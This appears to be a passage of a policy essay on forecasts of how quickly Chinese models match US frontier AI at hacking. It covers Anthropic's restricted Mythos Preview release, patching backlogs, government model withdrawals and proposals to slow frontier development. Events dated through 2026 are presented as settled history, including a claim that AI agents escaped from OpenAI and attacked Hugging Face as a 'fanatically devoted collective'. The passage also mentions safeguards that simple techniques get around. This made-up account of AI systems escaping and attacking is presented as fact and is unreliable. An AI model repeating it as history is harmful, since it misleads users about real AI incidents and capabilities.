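| McGuire | April 2026 | About 7 months; 18 or more with tighter controls | Hacking | China has it | Probably Epoch AI's index |
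| Amodei | May 2026 | 6–12 months | Hacking | China has it | A guess |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | "At least several months"; 12–24 by 2028 with tighter controls | General | China has it | Unnamed estimates; America's lead in chips |
| Nickel and Miller | June 2026 | At most 6–12 months | Hacking | China builds it or gets access | "Recent estimates" |
| Sacks | June 2026 | 6–9 months | General | China has it | None given |
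| Tang | June 2026 | Before early 2027 | Fable 5's level | China has it | None given |
| Five Eyes | June 2026 | "Not years, it is months" | Hacking | Unclear | None given |
| Garbarino | June 2026 | "Months, if not now weeks" | General | China has it | Talks with industry |
| McGuire | July 2026 | About 6 months in hacking, 6–8 overall | Both | China has it | Tests of Kimi K3 |

Nearly all of these forecasts estimate when a state will catch up. A hospital worried about ransomware needs to know when anyone can download the capability, which could be the same week a state obtains it or much later. The closest thing to a forecast of public availability is a journalist's reading of the Five Eyes warning, which mentioned neither China nor public release. The agencies wrote that frontier models would transform hacking within months, and CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* took this to mean that the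 public would have such models within the year.

Some politicians gave no number for how far behind China was. In January 2026 Trump claimed that America led "by a lot", while the experts PolitiFact consulted thought China was just months behind. By June, Bessent was saying that America's "biggest risk" on AI was that China could get ahead, according to *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026), an article posted by Senator Jim Banks's office.

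### Where the numbers come from

Mahmood (2026), in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, told Congress that Chinese AI is "generally considered" to be about seven months behind. A footnote cites Epoch AI's three-year average, which comes from a general index, most of whose benchmarks are unrelated to hacking. The think tank AEI repeated the figure in its write-up of the hearing as a statement about China's frontier AI capabilities.

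McGuire used the same figure for the same gap eight days after Mahmood's testimony. The published summaries of his article do not give a source, but it is probably Epoch AI's average. McGuire applied the figure to Claude Mythos Preview and treated it as the time left to defend power grids against Chinese hacking tools, although Epoch AI's figure is a historical average for general ability.

Amodei's estimate of six to twelve months has no published calculation behind it, and the range was circulating before he gave it to Fortune. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* translates an April passage in which the Chinese outlet Founder Park imagined him selling protection from Mythos and warning that evil nations were only six months to a year behind. Nickel and Miller's "recent estimates" cover the same range, so they may well be Amodei's guess without his name or his hedge. China Books Review's *Before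 parity* says he believed that open-source developers as well as Chinese ones would replicate Mythos within that time. If he said only what Fortune quoted, that retelling changed a forecast of when a state would have the capability into a forecast of when the public would.

Sacks's estimate of China's lag in AI rose while the measured gap in hacking fell. In June 2025, when he was still in office, he told a conference that China was "maybe" three to six months behind, according to Alper. A year later he said six to nine months. Over roughly the same period, AISI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag in hacking fell from between six and ten months to between four and seven. Sacks was talking about AI in general, so both sets of estimates could be right. But he gave no basis for either of his figures, and he used both to argue against regulation.

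McGuire at least cited a test of hacking for his later estimate. Shortly after Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, he told Froman (2026), in *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, that a joint American and British assessment had put K3 about six months behind in cyber capabilities. The assessment gave no lag in months, so somebody else must have converted its findings into one, though six months is reasonable for K3's network results.

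Apart from that test, the only possible sources for most of the specific figures are Epoch AI's index and CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, and both mainly measure general ability. AISI didn't publish its direct measurement of the lag in hacking until July, after nearly all of the forecasts. Widespread agreement on six to nine months is therefore weak evidence that the estimate is right.

### Why a general lag is not a hacking lag

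Kimi K3 seemed to be at the frontier or far behind it, depending on the test. Its release led Anastasios Angelopoulos, who heads the ranking site Arena, to write that open Chinese models were surpassing closed American ones, and Fortune (2026) reports that K3 topped Arena's ranking for building websites and other user interfaces. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot chose, and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. Yet K3 was far behind the leading American models at building exploits. An official who relied on Arena's ranking and Moonshot's benchmarks would have thought that Chinese developers had caught up by July.

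The claim that China had already caught up in early 2026 was also based on Arena ratings. Fortune (2026) reports that the gap between American and Chinese models shrank from over 300 points in May 2023 to 39 in March 2026, and Axios summarised Stanford University's report on it as suggesting that Chinese models had "largely erased" the American advantage. But these ratings reflect how models perform in ordinary conversations rather than in hacking.

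Different parts of hacking can also have different lags. Epoch AI's separate index for hacking mostly measures how well a model exploits flaws. Epoch found no public benchmark for finding flaws in source code that was hard enough to separate the best models. The security company AISLE claims that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. AISLE sells a competing product, and recognising a flaw is easier than picking it out of millions of lines of code. Still, followers may already have had much of this ability in April, although the estimates implied they would need another half a year to get it.

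Epoch AI's hacking index produced a second seven-month figure, Mythos Preview's lead over the earlier trend in hacking, which is easy to confuse with the first. Anyone who expected Chinese developers to stay seven months behind that trend should have planned for them to take 14 months to match Mythos Preview.

### What the estimates take for granted

A planner who counted McGuire's seven months from April 7, 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, would have expected Chinese models to catch up around November 7. The table shows how changing each assumption separately affects that date.

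| Assumption | China has it | Anyone can download it |
|---|---|---|
| Lag of 7 months, immediate release | November 2026 | November 2026 |
| Lag is the shortest on Epoch AI's record, 4 months | August 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lag is the longest on that record, 14 months | June 2027 | June 2027 |
| China stays 7 months behind the old trend in hacking | June 2027 | June 2027 |
| Chinese developers lose half their computing power | March 2027 | March 2027 |
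| The first follower withholds its model for 3 months | November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Lag runs from Anthropic's first internal use, February 24 | September 2026 | September 2026 |

Mahmood argued that the lag's steadiness was evidence of copying, because distillation would naturally keep China a consistent few months behind, while independent research would be very unlikely to. The argument has some merit, since a developer that trains on the leader's answers has to wait for the leader's next model. But the lag has varied between 4 and 14 months, which is not very steady. Falling training costs and shared research methods could also keep a follower within a year of the leader without copying.

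The longer estimates all assume that followers lose access to chips and to stronger models' outputs. Anthropic supports its estimate of 12 to 24 months with an analysis that puts Huawei's output of AI computing power at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic also cites a study in which America would have about 11 times as much computing power as China if export controls tighten.

The sixfold yearly fall in the computation needed for a given ability allows a rough check. Starting from a lag of seven months, the required cuts are:

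| Target lag | Extra months | Cut in followers' computing power |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 5 | 2-fold |
| 18 months | 11 | 5-fold |
| 24 months | 17 | 13-fold |

By this arithmetic, strict enforcement, which Rhodium Group expects to double America's advantage, would be enough to reach Anthropic's lower figure but far from enough to reach its upper figure or McGuire's 18 months. The rest would have to come from blocking distillation or from leading labs using their own models to speed up their research, both of which Anthropic expects to matter. McGuire also believes that China would fall years behind without any American technology; by the same arithmetic, two extra years would require a 36-fold cut.

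In April, Founder Park was more pessimistic about China's prospects. It argued that once leading labs stop selling their best models, trailing labs can no longer distil them and will struggle even to learn how they solve problems. The consulting firm IDC's analysts in China also expected the gap to widen in areas such as finding unknown flaws. The gap might have widened if Anthropic had kept models of that class private, but it released Fable 5 two months later.

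Chinese developers seem to have kept their access throughout the forecast period. McGuire told Froman that, according to the White House, the banned American chips behind K3 were in Thailand. He added that K3 often identifies itself as Claude when users ask. In September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA were still warning about "industrial-scale" distillation by Chinese companies (NSA, 2026). Events in 2026 were therefore a fair test of the seven-month estimate but not of the 12-to-24-month estimate.

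Forecasters rarely discussed whether a follower would release its model. Anthropic wrote in May that Chinese labs seemed to be moving away from open source and keeping their best models proprietary. This would have given the public more time to prepare, but Moonshot and Zhipu went on to publish their best models' weights after delays of no more than about two weeks. ChinaTalk described a different scenario, a staged release in which Chinese ministries and large state companies get the model first, trusted technology companies get it two months later, and most Chinese companies wait another few months. The security services search for flaws to use abroad while everyone else waits, so a hospital would learn very little from even a correct forecast of when China will have the model.

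Every estimate also treats the best known models as the best that exist. Anthropic was using an early Mythos Preview six weeks before outsiders heard of it, and a Chinese developer or ministry could have a secret model too. Irene Zhang of ChinaTalk thinks one would be easy to hide, since nobody can confidently estimate China's computing power and one more private system would not stand out among so many new data centres. Staff would be harder to hide because China's best researchers are few and know one another. If a secret Chinese model does exist, the state's window ended earlier than any public test could show.

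Anthropic's paper also assumes that the lead in 2028 will be decisive. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* objects to the idea that only the next two years count, and notes that Amodei set out a similar pair of scenarios in January 2025. The date of catching up would matter less if the competition continued long afterwards.

### How the forecasts have done

Forecasts about hacking need a start date as well as a length. The range of six to twelve months was current on April 7, Amodei repeated it on May 5, and Nickel and Miller used it on June 7. Six months from those dates is October 7, November 5 and December 7. The earliest forecast date moved two months later because nobody shortened the range as time passed.

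Amodei was describing how far behind Chinese models were, so his range should be counted from the announcement of Mythos Preview. Nickel and Miller wrote about the time America had left, so theirs is counted from publication. The table scores these and the other forecasts against results up to December 2026.

| Forecast | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Sacks, 2025: 3–6 months, general | A Chinese model passed OpenAI's o3 after 9 months | Too short |
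| Hassabis: about 6 months, general | K3 passed the level of January's best model after 8 months | Slightly short |
| Mahmood and Sacks, 2026: 7 and 6–9 months, general | 7 to 9 months for GLM-5.2 in June, 4 to 5 for K3 in July | Held, but soon out of date |
| McGuire, April: 7 months, hacking | 6.6 months for network attacks, about 4 for exploits on one test | Held for networks, perhaps too long for exploits |
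| Amodei: 6–12 months, hacking | The same | The same |
| Amodei: other labs 1–3 months behind | OpenAI matched Mythos in under 3 months on key benchmarks | Held |
| Nickel and Miller: at most 6–12 months | 4.6 months after the article, for network attacks | Held as a maximum |
| Tang: before early 2027 | K3.1 Pro in October | Held for networks and general ability, open for exploits |
| Five Eyes: months, not years | Open-weight models with similar abilities by the autumn | Held, but very vague |
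| Garbarino: months or weeks from parity | Still behind the newest American models at hacking | "Weeks" failed, "months" open |
| Anthropic and McGuire: 12–24 and 18+ months with tighter controls | No test yet | Too early |

The network results come from Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the 6.6-month figure depends on a model that matches Mythos 5 being at least close to Mythos Preview, which is probably true. On the security company Irregular's test suite of multi-step attacks, Mythos 5 completed 36.7% of runs, Mythos Preview 29.2% and the next-best Anthropic model 16.6%.

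A seven-month forecast is wrong if it is measured from the release of Mythos 5 instead, because K3.1 Pro matched that model in only four and a half months. But McGuire and Amodei spoke before Mythos 5 came out, and the public had known about nearly the same ability since April. Tom's Hardware confused Mythos 5 with an earlier model when it wrote that Anthropic had previewed Mythos 5 in early April. A reader who relied on that date would overestimate China's catch-up time for Mythos 5 by two months.

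The evidence on exploits conflicts. Zhipu launched GLM-5.3 just over four months after Mythos Preview was announced, and on one test it built nearly as many working exploits as Mythos Preview. If that counts as a match, McGuire's estimate was almost three months too long and Amodei's whole range was wrong. However, GLM-5.3's ExploitBench score does not show that it reached the American models' level, only that it more than doubled its predecessor's score. There is also no independent exploit result for K3.1 Pro, so nobody can yet say whether a Chinese model has matched Mythos 5 at writing exploits.

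Garbarino made a different kind of forecast, about parity with the United States, whose models keep improving. GLM-5.3 came out about seven weeks after his statement and K3.1 Pro four months after it, and both reached levels that American models had reached in the spring. By December, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models were breaking into a simulated network that K3.1 Pro never entered, though K3.1 Pro had overtaken GPT-6 Astra on a general index. K3.1 Pro had therefore reached parity on some measures, but not on the ones that most worried Garbarino's committee.

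McGuire's estimate of seven months was very close for network attacks, but probably with some luck, since two errors seem to have roughly cancelled out. The lag in general ability had fallen to four or five months by the time K3 came out, which should have made his estimate too long, but Mythos Preview had also jumped ahead of the earlier trend in hacking, which should have made it too short.

Amodei's range was accurate only near its short end. A company that planned around nine months, the middle of the range, would have expected to be ready in early January 2027. K3.1 Pro's weights were due two months before that, and GLM-5.3's had been public since the end of August. The lower figure was always the better one to plan around, because a successful attack is worse than the expense and inconvenience of being ready too early.

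But even an accurate forecast doesn't guarantee that anyone prepares. Before OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024, it told senior American officials that it was four to six months ahead of its competitors, according to The Washington Times (2025). DeepSeek released R1 four months after that model. OpenAI's Katrina Mulligan, who had worked with those officials, said R1 still stunned people in government and industry.

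The forecasts that depend on tighter controls will take longer to judge, because the November rule on foreign data centres came too late to affect K3.1 Pro. McGuire predicted in July that the American lead would be larger a year later. Models that Chinese companies train in the first half of 2027 will provide the first real evidence. If they still arrive within about seven months, a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 will look unlikely.

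## What restraint by the leading labs achieves

Followers took roughly five to seven months to match Claude Mythos Preview at hacking, so Anthropic's restraint gave defenders about that much time. How much this helped depends on how defenders used the time.

### Who got early access

Anthropic's first partners in Project Glasswing included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco and JPMorgan Chase. Goldstein noted that OpenAI was conspicuously missing. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company added about 150 organisations on June 2, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications, from more than 15 countries. Each had to meet its security requirements before getting the model. Anthropic estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect over 100 million people.

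In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the best available hacking tools. About 200 had Mythos Preview, or at most one in a thousand. Glasswing's benefits reached further than that ratio suggests, because one fix by Microsoft or Apple protects a great many people outside the programme. But a hospital also runs equipment and software from small suppliers, and most of those suppliers had no access.

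The newcomers also had less time than they were led to expect. In June, Anthropic thought many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. According to its later assessment of GLM-5.3, the first open-weight model of this class arrived in three months.

OpenAI admits more people but varies what each may do. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels:

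| Level | Who gets it | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Anyone | General work, with the standard safeguards |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Verified defenders | Checking code, analysing malware, testing fixes |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | A small group under stronger verification | Authorised attacks on systems, to test them |

OpenAI illustrates the difference between the three levels with a published flaw in React, a common tool for building websites. The ordinary model refuses to write a working exploit. The trusted-access version writes one, along with a vulnerable test server, but declines to run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the third level, does run it. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less and does not intend it to be much more capable than the others.

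The Decoder rated GPT-5.5-Cyber roughly on par with Mythos on cyberattack benchmarks. So within a month of Anthropic's announcement, a second company had a model with similar ability and was also limiting access to it. If OpenAI had released it without restrictions, Anthropic's restraint would have delayed the spread of this capability by one month instead of five.

### How many flaws defenders fixed

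Glasswing's partners found over ten thousand serious flaws in about six weeks, according to Anthropic. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them serious. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Companies can fix their own code quickly, as Mozilla did with the flaws the model helped it find in Firefox. Anthropic has not published a total for how many of the flaws found by partners have been fixed.

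Better figures exist for open-source software, which Anthropic scanned itself. The company reports flaws to each project's maintainers, who are often volunteers. The May figures below come from eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags*, and Coopersmith (2026) recorded some of them at the time in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The later figures come from the same dashboard, which Anthropic (2026) last updated in November.

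| Open-source flaws | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed by reviewers | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a fix | 97 | 629 |

Between those dates, maintainers fixed about 100 flaws a month, while Anthropic reported about 650. By November, 4,458 reported flaws had no known fix. At about 100 fixes a month, clearing them would take almost four years, even if Anthropic reported no more.

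The window is easily long enough to fix a single flaw. In May, Anthropic said serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. By industry convention, researchers then wait about 45 days before publishing details so that users can install the fix. A flaw reported at the beginning of July could therefore be patched, and the fix widely installed, by the end of August, when Zhipu published GLM-5.3's weights. The two-week average is probably too low, though, because it leaves out flaws that haven't been patched yet, including the slowest cases.

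Most flaws spent the window waiting to be checked, reported or fixed. Anthropic pays outside security firms to check findings before reporting them, because maintainers already receive a flood of poor AI-written bug reports, and this checking limits how fast reports go out. Even so, some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. In May the company also pointed out that many reports were less than 90 days old, and that some fixes go uncounted because maintainers publish them without an advisory. By November, all the reports made by May were more than 90 days old. Even if all 629 fixes were for flaws reported by May 22, three in five of those flaws still had no known fix after more than five months.

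In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier found it "weird" that so little had been patched and complained that the company withheld details and expected people to trust it. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, went through the public records after almost five months and found 202 fixed flaws in Anthropic's detailed ledger but 421 on its dashboard. Among the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers 51.3%. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data about software flaws, but anyone can check his counts against the ledger.

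If maintainers are right about severity, barely half of the flaws Claude rates as serious really are. The backlog is then less alarming than it looks, but it still includes a great many serious flaws. Patches also protect people only once they are installed, and Anthropic's count doesn't measure installation.

Restricted access may not have been the most productive part of the effort. In three weeks, business customers used Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch over 2,100 flaws in their own code, more than three times as many as open-source maintainers had fixed by November. Many of the customers' flaws were probably easier to fix, but the comparison suggests that who is responsible for fixing the code matters more than which model found the flaw.

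### Government control of releases

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models. It calls for a voluntary framework under which companies give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaims any licensing requirement. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted the order to make testing mandatory for risks such as hacking and biological weapons, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). He compared frontier models to aeroplanes, which must pass technical tests before they carry passengers.

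Two days after that report, on June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. eWeek describes the directive as forcing the company to disable Fable 5 worldwide. Both models became available again on July 1. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), concludes from these cases that the United States now has a licensing system in practice, regardless of the order's wording.

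The best argument that the withdrawal protected people is that nobody yet knew how well Fable 5's safeguards would hold. Only its classifiers kept the public from Mythos-class hacking ability. If someone had found a reliable way around them in the first week, it would have been much better to learn of it while the model was switched off. The withdrawal also interrupted any distillation of Fable 5 in the weeks before Kimi K3 came out.

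But the order applied only to a company that was already restricting the capability. Even if officials had extended the 19 days to a year, criminals could still have downloaded GLM-5.3 at the end of August.

Critics of such orders can also argue that they send users to Chinese models. The timing was unfortunate, because Zhipu released GLM-5.2 on June 16, four days into the withdrawal. A foreign company choosing a model that summer could see that Washington might cut off access to an American one overnight, a risk that doesn't apply to downloaded weights. Hugging Face, itself an American company, used GLM-5.2 to defend its systems that summer.

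It would be hard to prove that many customers left because of those 19 days. Fable 5 had been on sale for only a few days, so few businesses could have come to depend on it, and older Claude models stayed available. K3's quality also easily explains its popularity in July. Any damage would come from repeated interruptions. A customer may forgive one but will want a backup after the third, and an open-weight model is the obvious choice.

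The administration took a gentler approach on September 29th, when Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence", his preferred name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Audits might improve a leading lab's safeguards, but they don't affect when a follower releases its models.

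### Slowing development

Some people inside the leading labs want to slow the development of models, not only their release. In an open letter of July 28, *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 AI company employees asked the US government to back an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Amodei (2026) took up the phrase in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His reasons were that AI was speeding up AI research and that the agents that escaped from OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He worried that a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

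At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned this into an outline for legislation. Its closest proposal to a speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much stronger new model to improve future ones. The company could still sell the new model during that time.

Parekh reports that, as a first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model this way and will delay the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Two weeks may be about as long as a leading lab can wait if its rivals don't. A 90-day wait could use up Anthropic's whole lead over its American rivals, so Amodei wants a law that would require OpenAI and Google to wait too.

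Restraint by the leading labs would not bind Moonshot. *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) made this objection to the September essay, and Trump held the same view that week. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei replies that America has other ways to slow China, mainly chip controls, and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

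Whether the leading labs can hold back and still stay ahead depends on the size of their lead and on how much followers rely on them. If a 90-day wait delays the leaders' next model by three months and followers carry on at their own pace, a four-month lead shrinks to one month and an eight-month lead shrinks to five. If followers depend so heavily on copying that they slow down just as much, the lead stays the same.

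| How much followers slow down | 4-month lead becomes | 8-month lead becomes | Attackers get the capability later by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1 month | 5 months | 0 months |
| Half as much as the leaders | 2.5 months | 6.5 months | 1.5 months |
| As much as the leaders | 4 months | 8 months | 3 months |

A 60-day wait shortens a leader's lead by at most two months, compared with three for a 90-day wait. But either wait could recur with every big improvement, and two 90-day waits would be enough to move independent followers past a leader that started four months ahead.

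The last column matters most for defence. In the top row, followers don't slow down, so attackers get the capability on the same date as before. But the leader demonstrates it three months later, which gives defenders three months less warning. Slowing the frontier helps against hackers only to the extent that it slows the followers too.

These figures assume that the whole wait turns into delay, which overstates the loss of lead because researchers can keep using their older models. In more detailed modelling for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates the effect of a 60-to-90-day wait applied to every improvement from January 2027. It would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. By the second milestone,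 a four-month lead over independent followers would be nearly or completely gone, and an eight-month lead would have shrunk by about half. Lifland expects Anthropic's 14-day wait, if the company keeps it up, to delay the same milestones by two and four weeks respectively, and the six-week pretraining delay to set back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. All of these estimates are medians from very wide distributions.

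### Whether followers would slow down too

Followers learn from the leaders but don't seem to need access to the leaders' best models. Mythos Preview was never on public sale, so nobody could have distilled it through an ordinary account, yet followers caught up within about half a year. They may have needed little more than better algorithms, older Claude models to learn from, their own post-training and the knowledge that such a model was possible.

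When the frontier jumped ahead in the spring of 2026, followers kept roughly the same lag, which means they sped up too. This is one sign that the leaders set the pace, and followers might also slow down if the leaders did. Amodei concedes that being ahead "accelerates the field". But a jump shows followers what to aim for, and they keep that knowledge during a pause. Moonshot could spend the three months catching up to existing abilities and then start working out the next ones by itself. Its delay would probably fall somewhere in the middle row of the table, and would be smaller if its own models can do much of its research.

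This uncertainty matters less for Amodei's main purpose, which is to give researchers time to learn how to control AI systems that help build their successors. Time at a leading lab is useful for that even if Moonshot never slows down. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

A wait of 60 to 90 days achieves nowhere near that much. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so it would need an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States was serious, try hard to negotiate, and resume only if the talks failed. Amodei rejects a pause because he thinks authoritarian states must not be first to build powerful AI. The lead is only four to eight months, so I find it hard to see how either plan works without China's cooperation.

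### The pressure to stop waiting

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Amodei wants to set the pace of a race his own company is winning. Karpf agrees that competition for customers and investors could produce the worst outcomes, but he doesn't think the industry should regulate itself. David Sacks went further and called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to the Axios article *AI leaders beg*. A speed limit does favour whoever is ahead when it starts. But Anthropic also gives something up by waiting, and Amodei is asking for outside evaluators and for a government with the power to block his models.

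*Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents the standard model of this kind of race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows the work, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s*, and otherwise there is a disaster for everybody. A team values winning safely at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how much the teams dislike losing to each other.

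Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake it by choosing just under *s* − Δ, which is worth about *s* − Δ to the follower. Staying behind is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The follower therefore stays behind as long as

*s* ≤ Δ/*e*,

and this is the most safety the leader can afford. With a lead of 0.4 and complete enmity (*e* = 1), the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the risk of disaster is 60%. If the teams mind losing only half as much, the risk falls to 20%. If the lead then halves, it goes back up to 60%.

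In this model, adding more teams can also make the race more dangerous. So can better information about rivals, because a team that knows it is slightly behind also knows how much safety it must give up to win. This creates a dilemma for anyone who publishes measurements of the lag, because defenders need them but a leading lab can also learn from them how little time it has.

The race model assumes that once one developer wins, the others no longer matter. This may be a fair description of a race to build AI that can take over all further research. It fits hacking poorly, because Moonshot can end the public's window even if it reaches the same capability after Anthropic, provided it publishes what it builds. The model is therefore more useful for explaining why Anthropic and OpenAI might cut corners than for predicting what followers will release.

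The leading labs have written this pressure into their safety frameworks. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, and must announce the adjustment publicly. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework presents its measures as recommendations for the whole industry, on the grounds that they protect society only if all relevant developers do something similar. Anthropic's policy used to contain a clause much like OpenAI's. When the company rewrote the policy in February 2026, it separated what it would do alone from what it thought everyone should do and dropped its promise to stop training a model whenever its safeguards weren't ready.

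No lab is publicly known to have invoked such a clause. OpenAI promised to say so if it did, so the lack of an announcement is fairly good evidence that it hasn't. The condition has arguably been met since the end of August, when Zhipu released GLM-5.3 with safeguards that simple techniques could get around. Anthropic has if anything become more cautious since then. Competition seems instead to have led labs to rewrite their policies, which needs no triggering event and attracts less attention than breaking a promise would.

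The clauses make some sense for a fixed level of ability. Once anyone can download a model that writes exploits, refusing to write the same exploits protects few people and hinders defenders. But a leading lab's current model can do more than a follower's model, so Moonshot's release of K3.1 Pro gives OpenAI no reason to lift the restrictions on abilities that only GPT-6 Astra has.

Amodei thinks competition can also spread good practices. He tells new employees to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. Mowshowitz likes the idea but points out that Anthropic also induces others to race by racing to stay ahead. The followers' record modestly supports Amodei's view, since Zhipu's delay and Moonshot's data filter both came after Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, though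 Zhipu's delay lasted only two weeks.

### Agreements between governments

Followers would have to wait much longer than that to make a real difference, and an agreement with Beijing is the most direct way to make them wait. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in late September, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the next meeting was due by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts side by side, and they are nearly identical except that the American one uses Trump's name for the technology.

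Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that either side should be able to send a prompt warning about a serious incident with one of its models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that in mid-November there was still no public statement on who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Even a well-run channel would have little effect on the window, because it carries news of accidents only after they happen. It might have the separate benefit of stopping one government from mistaking a runaway AI agent for an attack by the other.

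In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri proposes that the two countries talk next about what developers must do before they release a system. This is much closer to what would lengthen the window. If both governments required, say, three months of testing and private access for defenders before anyone published the weights of a model with a given level of hacking ability, every follower in China would wait three months, and the window would grow by nearly as much. China's proposed export licences could provide the legal means.

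Beijing has its own reasons to limit open weights, and an agreement to do so would be easier to verify than most arms agreements because anyone can see whether a company has published its weights. The agreement would delay only the public's access, since each state could still use its companies' models in private, but that may make states more willing to sign.

A wider group of governments has so far agreed on less. On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web's article *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* reports that the signers promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta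 did not sign. Without the United States or China, the Paris Call has no authority over most of the developers that could end the next window.

### Resilience instead of control

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists at Princeton, think governments put too much hope in controlling models. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that nonproliferation is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, and they favour resilience, which spreads defences across society. Like Toner, they doubt governments could control AI the way they control uranium. To keep capabilities scarce for more than a few months, a government would have to restrict open weights, then access to closed models, and perhaps eventually the movement of researchers.

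They call an intervention "extraordinary" to the degree that it acts on harm that hasn't happened, burdens people who aren't responsible for it, and bypasses the normal process of government. The June withdrawal of Fable 5 comes close on all three counts. It was a precaution, it burdened Anthropic and its customers, and officials used an existing export power instead of a new law for AI.

Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is the fuzzer, a program that finds bugs by feeding software huge numbers of odd inputs. For years, fuzzers have been far better than people at finding certain flaws, and anyone can download one. They ended up helping defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders know their own systems and can test them more deeply. The comparison is limited because a fuzzer mostly produces crashes, and a skilled person still has to turn a crash into an attack, whereas GLM-5.3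 did that step by itself against Firefox.

Kapoor and Narayanan don't promise an easy transition. They recall that 15-year-olds could take down major shopping sites in the early years of the internet, and they expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk this time. They accept that short delays can help by giving defenders time to prepare. But because the available delay is so short, they would make spending on defence the urgent priority: hiring experts to attack hospitals' and utilities' systems before criminals do, paying rewards for finding flaws in more than just technology companies' products, and building early-warning systems.

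Glasswing's results support much of this. Anthropic's model could find flaws in almost anything, but there were too few people to check and fix them. At about 100 open-source fixes a month, three more months of restraint would have allowed about 300 more, against a backlog of thousands. Doubling the rate of fixing would have helped open-source software as much as doubling the window, without needing Moonshot's consent. Anthropic already pays for some help of this kind through an Open Source Security Foundation project that assists maintainers with bug reports.

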